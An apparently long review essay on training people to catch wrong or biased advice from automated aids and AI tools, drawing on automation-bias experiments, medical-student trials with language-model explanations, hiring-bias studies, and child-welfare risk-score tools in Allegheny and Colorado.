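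*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA from the late 1990s, describes experiments in which students flew simulated flights with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right. In the first experiment, with 80 students, those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives.

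They did so even though they estimated, on average, that the aid's directives were right only 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Evidently, underestimating a system's accuracy is not enough to make people check the gauge.

In the second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with one of three kinds of instruction.

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
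| You can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| You must check it | 3.31 |
| You must check it, plus a lesson on the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the lesson made a reliable difference. Displaying the word "Verify" next to each directive had no effect, and neither did adding a second crew member. Students who had the lesson still followed 43% of the wrong directives, and nothing in the experiment reduced the number of missed events. Skitka does not report whether the lesson made students reject more of the correct directives.

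Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had participants supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The researchers told all participants that the aid could fail, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, though some still made errors. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report that 21% of participants in that experiment followed a wrong diagnosis.

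A companion experiment used missed alarms instead of wrong diagnoses. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students and analysed the results of 23. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. One group practised with an aid that missed two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had detected. The other group practised with an aid that made no errors.

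The 100-minute test contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. Of the participants who had only heard a warning, 80% overlooked that fault until the system was in an extremely critical state, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. At the second missed alarm, the rates were close, at 22.2% for the warned group and 18.2% for the trained group. The warned participants seem to have learned from a single failure what the warning had not taught them, but on a hospital ward that failure would involve a patient.

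The last fault came with a wrong diagnosis, which 74% of the participants followed. The two groups did about equally badly. Practice with missed alarms had made people watch the gauges more closely during quiet periods but had not made them check diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by the same team, practice with wrong diagnoses had led people to check diagnoses but not to watch more closely when the aid was silent.

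The groups had only about a dozen people each, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference at the first missed alarm is too large to attribute to chance. Other research gives some support to the finding that the benefit is specific to the type of error practised. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) tested people in a similar simulation a week after training and found that those who had practised with an aid that missed faults were very prone to follow wrong diagnoses. A hospital whose training modules contain only false sepsis alerts should therefore not expect its staff to catch more of the patients the software misses.

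The largest of the Berlin experiments tested how little exposure might be enough. Manzey and colleagues had 88 engineering students work with the aid, which gave half of them one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave every student a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before, 9 followed the wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had (4.5%).

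*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey wrote with Raja Parasuraman, concludes instead that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and occurs in experts as well as novices. The later experiment supports this if "prevented" means eliminated entirely, because two people with experience of failure still followed the wrong diagnosis, but it counts against the claim that training makes no difference. However, the students in Berlin had three advantages that few professionals have together: two practice sessions, exact knowledge of which readings would settle each diagnosis, and a test within hours.

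### Looking without seeing

A module that only teaches people to check more may not be enough, because Manzey and colleagues found that checking does not always catch errors. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had looked at and what those readings showed.

Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened every one and could have seen that the diagnosis was wrong, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one student knew the contradictory facts and accepted the diagnosis anyway. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four could not recall all the readings.

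The same thing happened in the team's previous experiment, where 11 of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had looked at everything necessary. People who caught the error spent longer on the readings that did not fit, while those who looked at these readings and missed the error spent no longer than usual on them.

A module should therefore ask users to enter the lactate value and state what it implies about the advice, which forces them to process it. If the module only has a box marked "I have checked the lactate", users can tick it after looking at the value without taking it in. The Berlin team did not test asking for the value in this way, but the recommendation follows fairly directly from the errors they recorded.

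### Newer trials with language models

A language model's wrong advice usually comes with a fluent explanation, so it may be harder to catch than a simulator's wrong gauge readings and diagnoses. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm a plausible explanation can do by giving 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations. One group saw no explanations, one saw correct AI-generated explanations, and one saw misleading ones that often drew a wrong conclusion from accurate premises.

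According to *Study*, a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026), students answered 21% of the questions correctly without explanations, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers were the ones the explanations promoted. For the most persuasive items, 82% of students in this group chose the promoted answer, compared with 18% in the control group. Both correct and misleading explanations raised confidence by about half a point on a three-point scale.

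These students were poorly placed to catch errors. If each question had five options, guessing would have scored about 20%, so the control group knew little that could have contradicted the explanation. The trial also gave each student either all right or all wrong explanations. It shows how vulnerable beginners are, but it didn't test whether training could make them less so. Cases with deliberate errors in a training module need to be ones users could plausibly solve without help, because otherwise the errors would only trick them.

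Explanations can help students who know more, but the same asymmetry partly remains. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with an AI system that was right 73% of the time. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The average gain across all cases was about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). A hospital could reasonably accept that tradeoff, but the students did not get better at noticing errors.

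Simple warnings have produced conflicting results. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three cases and then an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the diagnosis they had not chosen was correct. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning on screen and 15.3% without it. Vicente and Matute found that warnings about AI error reduced a biased system's influence on people sorting images of tissue by colour.

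The tasks may account for the difference. Anyone could see which colour dominated a tissue sample, so a warned participant who looked again could find the error. Kıyak and colleagues made their cases deliberately ambiguous, so a second look would not have resolved them. Their students also took very little of the advice to begin with. Even in the colour task, warned participants with AI made more errors than people who worked without it.

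*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a situational module with a chatbot, a pilot with 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, mostly those who had started badly, and fell for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the remaining students reported, so students could not judge from feeling influenced whether the influence was good. This is a strong argument for feedback and a debrief. However, the pilot measured only how the chatbot affected rankings during the exercise, not whether the exercise made students better at the next case.

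### DEFT-AI, a debrief for real cases

A supervisor can also hold the debrief after a real case. In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (*New England Journal of Medicine*), Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) proposed DEFT-AI, a method for such conversations between a senior clinician and a trainee who has used AI. They worry that trainees who let AI do their reasoning will lose skills, never develop them, or learn the AI's mistakes. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers.

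The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation for how to use AI. *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary on HealthManagement.org, describes the steps:

- **Diagnosis:** The supervisor asks how the trainee understood the patient's problem and arrived at possible diagnoses, which AI tool the trainee used and with what prompts, and whether its answer replaced the trainee's own thinking or added to it.
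- **Evidence:** The trainee gives the evidence for and against the diagnosis, and explains what is known about the tool and its limits. The supervisor may ask for the case again without AI, to see whether the trainee can manage alone.
- **Feedback:** The trainee reflects on what went wrong or was missing, in medicine and in the use of AI, and the supervisor responds.
- **Teaching and recommendation:** The supervisor teaches whatever was lacking and advises on how to use AI in similar cases. For risky or uncertain ones, the advice is to divide the work and keep the critical judgements. For routine ones, the trainee may work through the whole task together with the AI.

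Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* lists questions a supervisor might ask, including "How did you verify the AI-generated output?" In the invented sepsis case, an answer such as "I examined her and asked for a lactate" would be much better than "it seemed reasonable".

Nobody appears to have tested whether trainees supervised in this way catch more errors, though the University of California, San Francisco, already offers a teaching resource on the method, *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI*. The nearest evidence concerns supervised use of AI in general. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study by Xin and colleagues that followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of rotations. Students who engaged more with AI under supervision later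 reported higher AI literacy, which was associated with higher scores for critical thinking. But the students rated themselves, and keener students may simply have engaged more.

DEFT-AI has a practical weakness as training in catching errors, because it depends on whatever cases come up and most of them will contain no AI error. A supervisor and trainee could have the conversation every week for months without the trainee ever having to reject a wrong answer.

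### Why rare errors are hard to catch

If a hospital's system gives wrong advice in 2% of cases, a doctor who uses it for 200 patients will see about four errors. There is a 36% chance that the first 50 cases contain none (0.98⁵⁰). If each check takes two minutes, the doctor will spend almost seven hours checking all 200 cases to find about four errors, so it is not surprising that people stop checking.

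People also become worse at finding targets when they are rare, even when finding them is their only job, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. They stopped searching sooner when tools were rare, since they usually found nothing. Later work by Wolfe's group found that people also wanted more evidence before reporting a target, which is more a change in general suspicion than a loss of the ability to tell a target from clutter.

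Airports counter the effect with threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, a message explains that the threat was artificial. If the screener lets the bag through, a message reports the miss. Screeners therefore see threats much more often than passengers carry them, and they get feedback that the job otherwise almost never provides. In the laboratory, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people to keep finding rare targets afterwards.

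A hospital could borrow the idea. Adding six seeded errors to the doctor's 200 cases would make ten errors in 206, raising the rate from 2% to nearly 5%. The hospital could also use the seeded errors to test the training. But a false drug recommendation in a live patient record might hurt someone before it is removed, a risk that an artificial gun on a screen doesn't carry. Closed cases from the hospital's files are safer. If a seeded error does appear during real work, the software has to reveal it before the user can act on it.

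This may not work as well for advice, because looking for a gun in a picture differs from doubting a recommendation. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, whether the wrong diagnosis came after 5 correct ones or after 20 made no reliable difference. That result is only weakly reassuring, because even the longer session lasted just two hours, and the researchers note that such habits develop over months and years at work.

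### Could practice with errors teach people to distrust everything?

A course full of wrong advice may lead users to think the software errs more often than it does. To take invented figures, a doctor might follow 95% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice before the course, and 85% and 40% afterwards. In 200 cases with four errors, the doctor would then catch an average of 2.4 errors instead of 1.2, but would also reject about 29 correct recommendations instead of 10. If rejecting a recommendation means ordering a quick test, the hospital may accept that. If it means withholding treatment, the course has probably made care worse.

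Training that shows only errors could realistically make users reject good advice too. Students in Puppart and Aru's study rejected more right answers after reading about ChatGPT's faults, and Vicente and Matute cite evidence that people who see an AI system fail early can become too reluctant to use it. Students in Kıyak and colleagues' study were already ignoring most of the advice they received, so a course that featured only errors would push them to ignore even more.

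Yet the simulator experiments show little sign of blanket distrust. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, students who had experienced missed alarms did not check the aid's diagnoses any more than the others did. They distrusted only the function that had failed, which makes it harder for a trainer to cover everything in one lesson.

Manzey and colleagues asked students about their trust in the aid and recorded their behaviour. After one early failure, trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but checking did not decline as trust returned. Students who had met the failure looked at 97.4% of the necessary readings throughout the session, compared with 92.0% among those who had not, and did not take significantly longer. Checking the aid has much smaller drawbacks than rejecting it. Checking was easy in this task because a few readings could show whether a diagnosis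 was right. Users who cannot check a recommendation can act on their suspicion only by rejecting it.

The advice people saw during training in these experiments was also mostly correct. In Bahner and colleagues' study, the aid diagnosed eight of ten faults correctly and missed the other two, and in Manzey and colleagues' study a single failure was enough. About half the answers that Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers saw were wrong, yet those who received a bonus and immediate feedback did not reject more of the right ones. So even frequent errors need not make people distrust advice if they learn each time whether they judged it correctly.

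None of these researchers compared different proportions of wrong advice, so the best proportion is unknown. Trainers can still tell users how often the real system is wrong, explain that errors are much more common in the practice cases, and treat rejecting a correct alert as being as much a mistake as accepting a wrong one.

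## How can users recognise biased predictions, or predictions of the wrong outcome?

In a practice case, the user learns within minutes whether the advice was right. This feedback exposes individual errors, but some faults don't show up in single cases. The software may make most of its errors about one group of people. It may also predict something other than what the user has to decide, so that even an accurate prediction can be poor advice.

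### Why one case cannot reveal bias

Suppose the invented child-protection office receives 200 referrals a month, 100 about families in group A and 100 about families in group B. In each group, a child is in danger in 20 families. The software flags 16 of those 20 in both groups, so it is equally good at finding danger in each, but it raises more false alarms for one group than for the other.

| One month | Group A | Group B |
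|---|---|---|
| Families with a child in danger | 20 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 16 | 16 |
| Families with no child in danger | 80 | 80 |
| Flagged wrongly | 8 | 24 |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 40% |

A family in group B where no child is in danger is three times as likely to be flagged as a similar family in group A. The overall accuracy of 80% does not show this, because it is the average of 88% for group A and 72% for group B.

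If the office is open 20 days a month, a worker who handled every referral would see about ten a day, five from each group. Around three would carry a flag, typically one from group A and two from group B. Each flag would look reasonable, since the screen might list earlier referrals that really happened. The worker would usually not find out for weeks whether a child had been in danger. Even if the worker found out the same evening, group B would have more false alarms than group A on only about 60% of days. After a week, the worker would have seen around 2 false alarms among 20 safe families in group A and 6 among 20 in group B, a gap that could easily be chance.

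The worker might notice that group B gets more flags, 40 a month compared with 24. This could be because the predictions are biased against group B, or because children in group B are in danger more often. The office can only tell which from the outcomes, and these are hard to collect. If nobody visits most of the unflagged families, the office does not know how many of those children were in danger. If investigators judge group B more harshly, they will record some false alarms as correct flags. The office may therefore need information from other sources, such as hospital records.

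Someone who can see all the cases and get the software changed should therefore measure error rates by group, as part of monitoring. Warning users about the results would not help much. Workers who know that 60% of group B's flags are false still can't tell which ones, and if they discount every flag, they will miss children in danger.

Users can do more when they know what causes the errors. For example, if the monitoring team finds that most of the extra false alarms involve families whose neighbours have called several times about the same incident, training can teach workers to check who made the earlier calls, whichever group the family belongs to. It can also teach them to read a table like the one above and to report a pattern they suspect, even if they cannot prove it from their own cases.

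### People follow biased hiring recommendations

Recruiters see several candidates side by side, so they might find bias easier to spot. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Participants read five CVs for a job and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. Two of these were white men, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which someone chose him. Every remaining choice therefore included either two white candidates and one other, or one white candidate and two others.

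Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then with three sets of simulated recommendations in random order. One set was neutral. Another was moderately biased, at rates that the researchers had mostly taken from tests of three real language models. In the severely biased set, the AI recommended both qualified candidates of one race and neither of the others. For half of the 16 occupations, such as nurse practitioner, the job was well paid and of high status. These are the results for those jobs:

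| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

People chose evenly without AI, but when the AI was moderately biased, their choices matched its bias almost exactly. They resisted severe bias only a little, and for low-status jobs, such as housekeeper, they went along with it about 85% of the time.

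These figures show that the recommendations strongly influenced participants, but participants were not necessarily careless. They had to leave out one of four equally good candidates, so following the recommendation did not leave the employer with weaker candidates in any single choice. Each person also saw only one moderately biased set, and one is far too few to reveal a pattern. Severe bias was easier to see because the AI had divided the candidates by race, but people still mostly followed its recommendations.

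### What the implicit association test changed

The experiment also included something close to training, an implicit association test, which many employers use in courses on unconscious bias. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words or pictures into paired categories, here racial groups paired with high or low social status. Faster sorting for one pairing suggests that the person associates those two categories. Wilson and colleagues randomly assigned participants to take the test either before or after choosing candidates, and it took about five minutes.

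The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when people took the test before choosing candidates. The paper's evidence for this is weaker. People who chose candidates first favoured white candidates more for high-status jobs than for low-status ones. Among people who took the test first, this difference shrank or reversed. For high-status jobs, preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the change came from a 12.6% fall in preference for them for low-status jobs. The overall interaction between job status and task order was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but no comparison between individual pairs of conditions was.

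The result also provides little evidence on whether the test helps people resist AI. Wilson and colleagues do not report that it significantly changed how closely people followed the recommendations. The test seems to have made their choices less stereotyped in general. That would help against software that favours white candidates for high-status jobs, but could make matters worse if the software were biased the other way.

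It is not clear why the test had any effect. People's scores did not predict their choices, so the test probably did not work by helping them discover a bias and correct for it. It may have reminded them to think about race, or revealed the purpose of the study, which the researchers had tried to hide by telling participants that it compared human and AI recommendations. Participants did the two tasks one after the other, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would last until a recruiter's next working day.

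An employer could reasonably try a short exercise on stereotypes before a round of hiring, but should not count it as protection against biased software.

Among participants who said the AI's recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias in the stereotypical direction changed choices by only 4% on average, while severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49%. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people watch for the biases they already know about. Wilson and colleagues recommend that teaching also cover unfamiliar biases, which could arise within an AI system without matching any common stereotype.

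In a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 260 people received biased AI recommendations while choosing between German and Turkish candidates. People relied on the recommendations less when they noticed the bias. This makes teaching people to notice bias worth trying, but those who notice it may be more sceptical to begin with, so a course might not have the same effect. Jabbour's study of clinicians and heatmaps also found that making a fault visible does not ensure that people act on it.

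Direct tests of training against biased advice are therefore scarce, and the hiring experiment is only a partial one. A more direct test could give recruiters thirty past recommendations at once, some from biased software, and have them count who was recommended and who was not, because patterns of bias are hard to see in single cases. It is not known whether recruiters who practised this way would make fairer choices afterwards.

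### When software predicts a stand-in

Software learns from recorded outcomes, which are often only a stand-in for what the user cares about. A recruiter wants to know who will do the job well, but the records may only show whom earlier managers hired. The software could predict those hires accurately for every group and still give poor advice about who should get the job.

Researchers have studied this problem closely in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in child protection since 2016. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener gathers information and recommends whether to send an investigator. The tool gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will be placed in foster care within two years. A supervisor makes the final decision, but has to go through an override procedure to decide against an investigation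 if the score is 18 or higher.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The workers saw their task as deciding whether a child was in danger now. This differs from the tool's prediction in several ways:

| | What the tool predicts | What the screener must judge |
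|---|---|---|
| Event | Placement in foster care | Abuse or neglect that needs investigation |
| Time | Within two years | Now or very soon |
| Main evidence | Administrative records and a broad category for the allegation | The details of the call and the family's situation |
| Effect of the agency | The agency itself helps bring about the event | An investigation may remove the danger |

One screener pointed out that the agency's involvement would itself raise the risk of removal, because only the agency can remove children. A supervisor gave the example of a 15- or 16-year-old skipping school. The teenager's long history with public services could produce a high score, although truancy did not put a child of that age at high risk.

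The designers chose the two-year prediction to make workers think beyond the immediate allegation. That could be useful, because a family's history may contain warning signs that a short phone call does not. Some workers found the score helpful when they were unsure. But others rejected the idea of basing decisions on long-term risk, and even those who accepted it did not know how to combine a two-year forecast with their judgement of the current situation.

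Workers remembered brief instruction, years earlier, on how to run the tool and view the score, but few recalled anyone telling them which information it used. The county had published documentation for outsiders but deliberately told its workers little, because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

The workers taught themselves instead. They guessed a family's score before running the tool, discussed surprising scores with colleagues, and ran the same case with and without a relative to see what changed. They learned that repeated referrals raised the score and that younger children tended to get higher scores. But they also thought that more people in a report meant a higher score, when a larger number of children lowered it. One screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect, then watched the score rise after new allegations were entered.

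Despite the secrecy, workers formed theories about the tool and experimented with its inputs, and some of their theories were wrong. An hour of accurate teaching would probably have been better, but it could not have settled whether two-year risk was the right outcome to predict.

### Training for critical use

Despite these gaps, workers knew things that were missing from the tool's data. In one case, the score seemed high because the records included the child's father, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative who did not appear in the data. Screeners also recognised "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly reported each other and so drove up the score.

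*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a training goal called critical use, in which users weigh a prediction against their own knowledge, which the system lacks, including whether it predicts the right outcome. Critical use concerns how a person reaches a decision, whereas the usual measures of reliance count how often the decision matches a known answer.

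*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022) outlines two exercises. In one, workers decide real past cases with the tool's score in front of them and get immediate feedback. In the other, they guess the score from the case file and learn how close they were, much as the Allegheny screeners had done informally. The guessing exercise is easier to mark because each guess can be checked against the actual score. It teaches workers what changes the score, but not how to respond to it.

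Feedback on decisions is harder to give. Allegheny's existing performance measures were based on the outcome the tool predicts, and the 2022 design paper argues that this assumes workers should learn to act as the system would. The training's designers wanted social workers to help decide its goals and how to measure them.

The 2023 study was a randomised online experiment in which novices practised using AI predictions to screen reports of child maltreatment. Their decisions had no real consequences, and they could work through cases much faster than in a real job. Kawakami and colleagues measured when participants disagreed with the AI and examined the reasons they gave. After practice, the novices' disagreements came to resemble those of experienced workers. In their explanations, the novices drew on the written account of each case, which the AI model had not used, to work out when to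 rely on the prediction.

This is encouraging evidence that practice can teach people to use information the software lacks, a skill that general lessons about AI rarely cover. But although novices became more like experienced workers, this doesn't show that children would be safer. If experienced workers share a bad habit, novices may learn it too.

### Why an answer key is the wrong test

It would be unfair to test such training by comparing each decision with what later happened, which for this tool means whether the child was placed in foster care within two years. Two invented cases show why.

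A school reports a 15-year-old boy for truancy, and the tool gives a score of 19. The screener finds no sign of danger and recommends no investigation. Eighteen months later the boy's mother dies, no relative can take him, and he enters foster care. The screener was wrong according to the answer key, although nothing in the report called for an investigation.

In the other case, a caller is worried about a relative who has just moved in with a toddler, and the score is 3. The screener sends an investigator, who confirms the danger. The relative leaves, and the child stays at home. The screener's decision again counts as wrong under the answer key because no placement followed, even though the investigation is what prevented one.

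A worker could score better on this key by copying the tool, which would defeat the purpose of having a human in the loop. Kawakami and colleagues make the same point more generally, warning that comparing workers' accuracy with the tool's risks judging workers on "a task that they are not actually performing".

If there is no answer key and nobody can say that an override was wrong, prejudice and wishful thinking can pass for good judgement. A screener who sets aside a high score because the mother sounded respectable on the phone can also claim to know something the software does not, and may explain the decision in as much detail as a screener with a good reason. This is a serious worry because people have been known to override algorithms in ways that reinforce existing bias.

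Kawakami and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis of Allegheny County's records, in which De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers reliably detected and overrode erroneous scores. This supports the workers' overall judgement, but it does not show that any particular override was correct.

In training, a supervisor can at least examine a worker's reason for overriding the tool's score. "The father is in jail and has no contact with the child" is a fact that someone can check, that the tool did not take into account, and that bears directly on the child's safety. "The mother sounded respectable" does not bear directly on the child's safety. The office can also check whether workers override high scores more often for one group than another. These checks would still miss some poor overrides, because a worker can give a true and relevant fact too much weight. To find out whether overrides help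 children, researchers need an outcome that matters and that neither the tool nor the agency produces.

### A field experiment with hospital records

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) used such an outcome in a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. They could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years if the family had been randomly assigned to the intervention group. For the other families, they worked as before.

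Here, too, the tool predicted a stand-in for the outcome that mattered. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the current allegation. Before the trial, the workers' training used examples to show that they should not decide on the score alone. In one example, a child has no history and a low score, but state law requires an investigation because there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse. In another, a child with a long history may have a high score, but workers should not investigate if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect. In the meetings, the team heard the full report of the call before anyone looked up the score.

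The researchers then followed the children through statewide hospital records. Children in the intervention group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.068), and the standard error implies a range from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the way they combined them. The evidence for a benefit is therefore moderate, though the estimates for all six measures were in the same direction.

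The teams achieved this without simply following the score, which strongly suggests that they used it critically. They investigated about 30% of referrals overall, and access to the tool changed neither that rate nor the rate for children with high scores. With the tool, they investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health. Their discussion notes suggest that the score saved them some work in piecing together each family's history, and that they paid more attention to the family's structure and to what had changed.

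Grimon and Mills found no detectable effect on removals to foster care, the outcome the tool was built to predict. Their trial was too small to detect even a fairly large effect on removals, so this does not prove there was none. But a manager who judged the teams by removals alone would have missed the tool's benefit.

The trial also shows why it isn't enough for novices to resemble experienced workers. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. With the tool, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. The trial included only about 170 Black children, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Still, the result suggests that experienced workers can be biased, and that a score based on a stand-in may help correct their biases.

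The trial compared families whose scores the teams could see with families whose scores they could not. The same trained workers decided cases in both groups, so the trial did not test the effect of the training. The training, the team discussions, the legal rules or the workers' freedom to ignore the score may have kept workers from following it too closely. Comparing the two counties cannot isolate the effect of training either, because Allegheny's workers had both less training and a mandatory threshold.

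At the end of the trial, supervisors in Colorado recalled that the score only summarised a family's history and did not cover every kind of future risk. Trainers elsewhere can teach this distinction with two cases like Colorado's, one with a low score and a serious allegation, and one with a high score and no present danger. In hiring, the two cases could be a strong candidate with an unusual career, whom the software ranks low, and a weak candidate who resembles the people earlier managers chose, whom it ranks high.

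## How often does training need refreshing?

Supervisors in Colorado still remembered the main lesson of their training after 16 months, but workers in Allegheny County remembered little of theirs after several years. The Colorado teams had discussed scores in their meetings throughout those 16 months, which probably helped the supervisors remember the lesson.

An employer may need to repeat training because people forget it, because the system changes, or because users lose the ability to do the work without the software. Repeating the same course every year is unlikely to solve all three problems. It helps people who have forgotten the material, but does harm if an update has made the material wrong. Lessons about the system, whether repeated or updated, also don't give users practice at working without it, such as a doctor finding a tumour that no software has marked.

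### When people forget

Most of the experiments on AI training described so far tested people on the same day or within a week, so employers cannot learn from them how long the benefit lasts. Clerc and colleagues call for longer studies of what pupils retain.

The few longer-term results described above give some indication of how often training needs refreshing. Only about half of the pathologists mentioned the prostate cancer assistant's rule after eight weeks, although some may never have learned it. People taught a formula for medical probabilities lost most of their skill in five weeks, but people taught to draw grids or trees did not. Good teaching methods may therefore reduce the need for refreshers.

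The evidence on training intervals is better for resuscitation. In a 2019 trial, Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to practise chest compressions every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. After a year, 58% of the monthly group met a strict standard, compared with 26% of the three-month group, 21% of the six-month group and 15% of the yearly group. Only 26 people completed the monthly schedule, so the 58% figure is uncertain, but yearly practice clearly left most people below the standard.

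CPR training is only loosely comparable to training for decision support. Chest compressions are a physical skill that most staff rarely use, whereas a caseworker may see risk scores every day. But daily use gives little practice in catching errors if errors are rare and nobody points them out.

Training against misinformation is a closer comparison, because it also teaches people to doubt plausible content. Maertens and colleagues (2021) had people play a game that taught them the techniques of fake news by having them spread it. In one experiment, players rated headlines at regular intervals, and they were still better at recognising fake news as unreliable three months later. In another, without the regular ratings, the effect was no longer significant after two months. The experiments had different participants, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a short test can also work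 as a refresher.

In five experiments with 11,759 people, Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that text and video lessons could remain effective for a month, while the effect of games seemed to fade faster. When the effect faded, booster sessions that helped people remember the lesson strengthened it. However, participants were rating headlines, which has no consequences for anyone, unlike a decision about a patient or family.

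To counter forgetting, a sensible refresher is a few short cases every month or two, with immediate feedback. The system's advice should be right in some cases and wrong in others. The interval is a guess based on how well people retain other skills, so employers should adjust it after seeing how much their own staff retain.

### When the system changes

Even users who remember all their training can be wrong about the software after an update. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and over a year the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor continues to trust it.

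To use invented figures, suppose a tenth of the patients are elderly and the old version was always right about them. If all the new version's errors concern elderly patients, it is wrong about one in five of them. The software has improved overall, but the doctor still trusts it about elderly patients, the only group it now gets wrong.

Bansal and colleagues studied this problem with an online game. Players judged whether objects were defective, with advice from a simulated AI that made mistakes only on objects with certain visible features, such as blue squares. They earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also ask for a guaranteed correct answer, which earned nothing. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%.

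Players did better after the update if it introduced no new errors. If the new version made mistakes on different objects, they did worse than players whose AI had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn again when to trust it.

Keeping old habits after a system is updated can greatly reduce a player's earnings. Over 100 objects, a player who knows where the old version errs accepts its 80 right answers and earns $3.20. If the new version makes 15 errors, all on objects where the player has learned to trust the system, a player who keeps the old habit accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns 20 cents. If all 15 errors were instead among the 20 objects the old version got wrong, the same habit would still earn $3.20.

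Players learned after each round whether they had been right, so they could eventually correct their habits. A caseworker who waits months for an outcome would take much longer.

Bansal and colleagues also propose a way to measure how far an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

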